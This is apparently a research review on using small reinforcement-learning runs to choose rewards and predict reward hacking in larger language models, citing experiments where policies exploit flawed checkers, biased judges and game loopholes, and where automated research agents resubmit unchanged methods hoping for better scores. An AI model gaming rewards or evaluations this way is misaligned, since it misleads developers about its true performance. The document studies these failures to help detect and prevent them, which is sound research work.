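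Other warning measures also have limits. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector did poorly on at least one of five tasks, rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time (chance would give 50%). *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appear in a model's internal activations before they appear in its final answer, but tested this on only one benchmark. This method helps catch hacking in progress but doesn't predict whether a larger model will hack.

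### Forecasting a larger model from small runs

A small run can help predict hacking in a larger model if the small model hacks too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined hacking as starting at the first step where at least half the rollouts were hacks.

Their simulator tracks, for each training problem, the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from real runs. A hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others. Predicting a new run requires some rollouts from the larger model before RL, but doesn't require training that model.

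After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the onset of hacking for eight training recipes on the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave a larger error, 23.5%, and a lower correlation, 0.67. The timing of hacking therefore varies a lot between runs of the same recipe, so a single run without hacking may be due to luck.

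The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, but all used the same flawed rewards. The result therefore shows that small runs can rank recipes by when hacking starts, but not that they can rank rewards by how easily a larger model will exploit them. More rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier, which is consistent with the discovery arithmetic. A higher hack rate before RL did not always mean an earlier start.

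Models with 0.6 billion parameters hacked in Deng and colleagues' study, while Beigi and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion hardly did. One likely reason is that Deng and colleagues' prompts revealed something about the tests, whereas the other models saw only the problem. If so, the size at which hacking begins depends on how hard the flaw is to find.

### When size makes little difference

If a small model can exploit a flaw, a larger one may exploit it at a similar rate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers against a checklist. Each evaluation measured what share of the criteria the weak judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three stronger judges. That share started near 39% and rose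 by about 25 percentage points at every size.

A 7-billion-parameter proxy run would have revealed this problem if it had lasted long enough. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge and everything else unchanged, the model kept its gains to the end. The team ran each setup only once.

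Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the checklist, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the checklist. This gap shrank while the policy was really improving and stopped shrinking when it was not. Stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% in the stronger judges' score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The signal identifies a peak only once the run has reached it, so it does not help runs that end earlier.

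The stronger judge didn't fix the checklist. Judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. The checklist mostly rewarded including things, and the trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. A team that used the same checklist for its outer metric would have missed this problem at any scale.

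Smaller policies can exploit learned reward models too. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured true quality with two larger reward models. After 600 steps, 41 to 66% of the gain in training reward had no matching gain in quality. In one run, that share was only 7% at step 50. Quality levelled off near step 370 instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

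Two of their reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on them learned different faults. Policies trained on one invented details in 97 to 100% of test questions about made-up things, such as studies, laws, novels and companies. Policies trained on the other left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. A reward model's accuracy before RL is therefore a poor predictor of what a policy will learn from it.

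### Flaws that policies leave alone

Policies don't exploit every flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, incomplete coding tests wrongly accepted some programs, but the share of such programs did not grow over 800 steps. Rejecting every reward with a known error would therefore discard some that are good enough.

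Models of similar size can also respond differently. In one experiment in the survey, six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two Qwen models then began hacking within 100 RL steps, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted. But Beigi and colleagues found hack rates of 0.45 to 0.50 for base models of this size from Qwen, OLMo and Llama. A model that resists one exploit may still use another, so switching model families is not a reliable safeguard.

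Fixing the checker is more promising. On a set of logic puzzles, the training reward and true score began to diverge near step 250 under a loose checker but stayed close under a stricter one. In another experiment, retraining a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a stronger search might defeat them.

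Greater ability can also reduce exploitation. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that a model can earn either by proving that a claim is false or by asserting that it is true. Models that were better at producing the proofs bluffed less. This fits the 1 − p calculation, because a model gains less from an exploit when it can succeed honestly. A larger model may therefore exploit a reward less on the same tasks.

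Developers usually give larger models harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in games with deliberate loopholes. Most exploited the loopholes more often when the tasks were harder. The study didn't train the models, so it doesn't show how quickly RL would reinforce the exploits.

Published training experiments rarely use models above 32 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 that Gupta and Joshi surveyed used a Qwen model. No one appears to have independently replicated the size pattern that Beigi and colleagues found. At the frontier, Deng and colleagues cite an Anthropic post from August 2026 as reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. This suggests that exploitable rewards persist at the largest scale, but doesn't show whether smaller runs would have revealed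 them.

### What a clean small run shows

A run without hacking shows that one model, with one batch size, did not exploit the reward within a certain number of steps. Khatri and colleagues' standard setup produces 76,800 rollouts in 100 steps. If none is a hack, the average hack rate is probably below 1 in 25,600, since the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3 divided by the number of rollouts. At that rate, a run with Xiaomi's batch size could still produce about one hack per step.

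This calculation assumes that the team would recognize every hack and that the larger model tries the exploit no more often than the smaller one. Sampling from the larger model before RL removes the need for the second assumption. But if the exploit never appeared in 16 rollouts on each of 500 tasks, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,700, and the rate before RL doesn't determine when hacking becomes dominant.

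Repeating a small run reduces the chance of missing a flaw by luck. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed mostly into empty answers that the judge wrongly accepted. If each run has an even chance of collapsing, a single run misses the problem half the time, and three runs all miss it one time in eight. Repeats don't help if the model is too weak to find the flaw or if every run stops too early.

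Two rewards with the same error rate can also carry very different risks, depending on which wrong answers the checker accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found in its experiments that hacking grew more when an accepted wrong answer worked on many prompts, because learning it on one prompt made it more likely on the others. The paper recommends checking whether the model already gives the same kind of wrong answer across many prompts.

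A proxy run that ends in reward hacking is more informative than one that doesn't, because it shows a flaw the team can fix before the target run. The team shouldn't necessarily drop that reward, since the repaired version may be the best candidate.

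## What do developers do with small runs, and what makes them more reliable?

Developers use small runs mostly to discard bad rewards and to test single parts of a reward they already plan to use. They seldom train the final model with a reward that did worse in small runs, so their reports are weak evidence of how often small runs pick the right one. The most detailed comparisons come from small open projects. Anthropic published the clearest case of a method that failed to carry over to a production model, though it concerned training labels rather than RL rewards.

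### What DeepSeek learned from large runs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for correct answers and one for the right format, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale RL, and that retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the rest of the training. The first reason depends on scale, so a short trial on a small model could have favored a learned reward model.

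For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek did use learned reward models. R1's second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek applied their preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. A 400-step proxy run would be a fair test of that combination of reward and duration, but would give little reason to use the same reward for all 1,700 steps.

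DeepSeek also kept a reward that made the model perform slightly worse in an ablation. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. They kept it because people find the result easier to read. An ablation can only rank rewards by what its outer metric measures, and here the team also cared about readability.

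Some target runs change partway through. In the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536 at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. A comparison of rewards under the first limit would not have tested the conditions used in the last fifth of that run.

Other developers split the target run into parts. Lambert's *Q&A 3*, course slides that accompany *RLHF Book*, describes a newer recipe in which developers train a separate specialist for each domain and then distill the specialists into one model. Xiaomi trained an earlier model, MiMo-V2-Flash, this way. Splitting the run could make rewards easier to choose, because a team can compare math rewards on the math specialist alone, but any gain must still carry over to the distilled model.

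### One reward term, tested inside a long run

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, tested part of a reward by splitting a training run in two. Their model has 8 billion parameters. It searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. A language model judges each answer against criteria written for that question, and the main reward is

score = Σ wₖJₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

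where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and Jₖ is the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. During training, another language model compares the policy's latest rollouts and writes new criteria. The system drops criteria on which all the rollouts score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. Smaller rewards for format, searching and citations are added to this one.

To test whether the citation reward was still useful, the team took the checkpoint at step 650, when RL had begun to clearly improve the benchmark scores. The team then trained two copies to step 1,300 with identical settings, except that only one kept the citation reward.

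| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

This design avoids the main problems of a proxy run on a smaller model. The two copies are the same size as the real model and start with the same tendencies and pass rates, so no result has to transfer across model sizes.

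Branching also removes some of the noise. If luck before the branch adds a variance of σ₁² to the final score and luck after it adds σ₂², the difference between two separate runs has a variance of 2(σ₁² + σ₂²). The difference between two branches has a variance of only 2σ₂², provided that early luck affects both branches' scores equally. If the two sources of luck are the same size, the team needs half as many runs to detect a given difference. Branching also saves compute, since a shared start and two branches to step 1,300 take 1,950 steps in total, compared with 2,600 for two separate runs.

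However, the experiment only tested removing the reward at step 650. By then the policy may have learned to cite its sources well, and it could continue to do so without further reward. The result supports switching the citation reward off at that point, as the team did in its main run, but not leaving it out from the beginning.

Each branch was also run only once, and evaluation alone is noisy. The paper's two sets of scores for the finished model with the same browsing tool differ by 1.2 points on HealthBench and 1.1 on ScholarQA, so the 2-point gap on HealthBench is not much larger than the noise. The search engine is one source of variation. When the team repeated identical queries within a short time, only 7.67 of the top ten results were the same on average.

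The branches also cannot show how the rewards interact. Testing every combination of the three smaller rewards would take eight runs, and Shao and colleagues write that a full sweep was beyond their compute budget. Their final run alone took 27,000 GPU-hours.

### How long the other DR Tulu comparisons lasted

The team made several other comparisons on the same 8-billion-parameter model, all of which varied the reward.

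| What varied | Training steps | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria: general, written from memory, or written after a search | 500 | 54.8, 55.6, 56.7 |
| Judge and criteria writer: GPT-4.1 models or Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 59.6, 58.3 |
| Evolving or fixed criteria | 2,500 | up to 2 points apart |

The gap between evolving and fixed criteria grew during training, so a 500-step comparison would have understated the benefit of the evolving criteria. Both beat random rewards, which the team included as a control because its model came from the Qwen family.

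Some benchmark scores also improved late. On DeepResearchBench, the model scored 39.0 before RL, 40.1 after 1,000 steps and 45.4 at the end of the full run. A team that stopped at step 1,000 could have concluded that this kind of RL barely improved general research reports.

None of these experiments varied the model's size, so they are evidence about run length only.

### An ablation ladder that grades itself

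In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about RL on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) grades how reliable each ablation is and lists those that never finished. Most reports present their ablations as if all were equally reliable. Verma's experiments used LoRA to train a search agent with 4 billion parameters.

The agent's first reward was a plain sum of F1, which measured how closely the answer matched the reference, and terms that rewarded good behavior, such as basing answers on sources and avoiding wasted searches. At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right, and a proxy run that ended there would have shown nothing wrong. By step 1,000 that share had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit.

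Verma's solution was to reward good behavior only when the answer was at least partly right:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behavior

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer has an F1 of 0 and earns no reward for behavior. Verma then removed or changed parts of the method one at a time.

| Change | Result | Verma's grade |
|---|---|---|
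| F1 reward only | collapsed, with many needless searches; stopped near step 600 | strong |
| Plain sum instead of the gate | kept training, but did worse | strong |
| Constant weight instead of the gate | worst of the first four changes | strong |
| No Clip-Cov, a part of the algorithm that controls exploration | erratic training, worse on multi-step questions | strong |
| No reward for using sources | ran out of memory near step 618 | moderate |
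| No penalty for search cost | paused near step 250 | weak or pending |
| No penalty for redundant searches | not yet run | pending |

The grades clearly show which claims rest on finished experiments. They are less useful for judging whether a result would repeat, because the ladder lists no repeated runs or scores. A "strong" grade seems to mean that one model failed in a recognizable way.

Verma also found that a ranking based on 36 questions per dataset changed when the test grew to 500. Such a change is expected, because at an accuracy of 27% the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500.

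The gated reward could also behave differently on a larger model. It multiplies the behavior terms by F1 × σ(F1), which is 0.17 when F1 is 0.3 and 0.47 when F1 is 0.7, so these terms would count almost three times as much for the stronger model. If F1 is close to zero on nearly every rollout, they add almost nothing to the reward, and Verma warns against using the gate on tasks that hard. A team that tuned the weights of the behavior terms on a weak model would probably have to tune them again for a stronger one.

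### Small-model methods tried on Claude

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a method that worked on small models but not at production scale. They set nine agents powered by Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

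where each term is a test score. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. After seven days, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging which of two chat responses was better. The agents reached 0.97.

The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

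The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right, partly from how strongly the untrained student prefers one response to the other. On the production data, those preferences were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. Whatever the cause, the signal the method relied on in the small experiment was nearly absent in the large one. A reward can fail in the same way if, for example, a stronger policy's rollouts no longer differ in the ways the reward's judge relies on.

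Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective. But the technical post gives that method a PGR of 0.78, so the team apparently never tried the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4. Even on the small models, some methods failed when the task changed. The best one scored 0.94 on math but 0.47 on coding, and another scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding.

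A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more success over a smaller range of model sizes. Agents searched for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each trial trained a model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU. For every problem, the selected method still beat the untrained baseline on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

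On the larger models, however, the team compared the selected methods only with no treatment. The selected methods still worked, but this comparison does not show whether they would still have beaten the roughly 150 other methods for each problem. The searches varied training methods and data, and did not compare RL rewards as such.

Chen and colleagues also worked on a frontier model, where they avoided the transfer problem by testing solutions on the model itself. An agent powered by Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best one reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Developers can search directly on the target model when each trial is this short, but not when a fair trial takes thousands of RL steps. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive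 extensive RL on other tasks.

### What technical reports leave out

The Sonnet 4 result is unusual because developers rarely publish failed transfers. Verma argues that the published runs are the small fraction that worked.

Reports can omit even basic parts of the training recipe. The KL penalty is an example, although it is usually part of the algorithm rather than the reward. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 report explains that the developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, while the Kimi K3 report doesn't mention it when describing the RL objective. Readers therefore can't tell whether Kimi's developers tested and rejected the penalty or never considered it.

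Selective reporting can make small runs look more reliable than they are. Suppose developers choose 20 rewards in small runs, and 12 prove to be good choices at full scale while 8 do not. If they publish all 12 successes but only 2 of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 86% instead of 60%.

Even complete reporting would not show whether the small runs ranked the candidate rewards correctly, because a team that uses only the proxy winner in its target run never finds out whether another reward would have been better. Good benchmark results show only that the chosen reward was adequate.

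### A procedure for choosing a reward

The evidence suggests six precautions, each against a different way that small runs can mislead. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but apparently nobody has tested all six together.

| Precaution | Failure it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match the target's model family and pass rates | the reward works only because of one family's pretraining, or gives the small model nothing to learn from | tested for families with different rewards; matching pass rates is an inference from the GRPO formula |
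| Tune each reward separately | a good reward loses because its learning rate is wrong | tested on pretraining data; inference for rewards |
| Use at least two model sizes | the ranking reverses as the model grows | reversal seen among training methods; inference that two sizes predict a third |
| Keep a shortlist | the proxy winner is not the target's best | tested on data choices and the split between SFT and RL; inference for rewards |
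| Use an independent outer metric | the policy exploits the reward | tested with rewards |
| Compare the finalists on the target | the small runs missed something | tested on one term of DR Tulu's reward; inference for entirely different rewards |

Lambert notes that larger models tend to need fewer RL steps, though not fewer GPU-hours, so comparing model sizes at equal step counts may be unfair. By inference, teams should compare rankings at similar points on the learning curves, for instance once each model's improvement has slowed.

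A simple test of whether reward rankings hold across two model sizes is to count how many rewards appear in the top four at both. If there are 16 rewards and the two rankings are unrelated, the top-four lists will share one reward on average and three or more only 2.7% of the time. If the lists share only one, the team has little reason to trust either list on a still larger model.

The benefit of keeping a shortlist depends on how closely proxy scores track target scores. Suppose the two sets of scores for 64 rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The reward with the highest proxy score then falls short of the best reward by an average of about 0.47 standard deviations of the target scores. If the team could identify the best of the top four by proxy score without error, the average shortfall would be about 0.15. With a correlation of 0.5, the same shortlist would reduce the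 average shortfall from about 1.2 to 0.5. In absolute terms, a shortlist helps most when the proxy runs are least reliable.

Small runs are more reliable when developers measure results independently of the training reward. In the DR Tulu experiments, a model that skipped supervised fine-tuning earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. Three of the four benchmarks used different judges from the one in training, which helped reveal the problem. The fourth, ResearchQA, used the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

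The outer metric should also cover several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimized only one, the improvement didn't generalize. In the main experiments, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, so excelling on one benchmark doesn't make up for neglecting another.

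If an automated agent runs the search, the team also has to guard against lucky scores. In 26 of 1,601 trials, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better result. A benchmark the agent never sees and new training runs for the finalists both reduce this risk.

The last step, adapted from DR Tulu's design, compares rewards on the target run itself. The team starts the run with the leading reward, saves a checkpoint, and trains one copy of it with each of two other finalist rewards for a while. It then continues with the branch that scores best on the outer metric.

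Here is what the procedure might take for the 64 rewards in the staged search, including a random reward as a control.

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 65 rewards with three seeds | 195 | 1,000 | 195,000 |
| Try four learning rates for the best 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Train those 16 on a larger proxy model with two seeds | 32 | 4,000 | 128,000 |
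| Train the best four for longer with two seeds | 8 | 16,000 | 128,000 |
| Add two branches to the target run | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The total is 535,000 GPU-hours, or 2.8% of the full-scale comparison. That is more than five times the target run, so few teams would do all of it for a single model. A team with only 16 candidates could skip the screening and would need about 340,000 GPU-hours. As a compromise, the plan in the table is to screen all the rewards at one learning rate and tune only the best 16, so a reward that does very badly at the default rate could drop out too early.

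The team also has to compromise on when to branch. If it branches late, the policy has already adapted to the leading reward, which could help or hurt the other finalists. Branching at the start gives every reward the same untouched policy, but shows only which one learns fastest early on. Doing both would take another 20,000 GPU-hours. If the team expects the choice of reward to matter much, that is probably a better use of compute than more screening, because the branches are the only runs in the plan on the model the developer intends to release.
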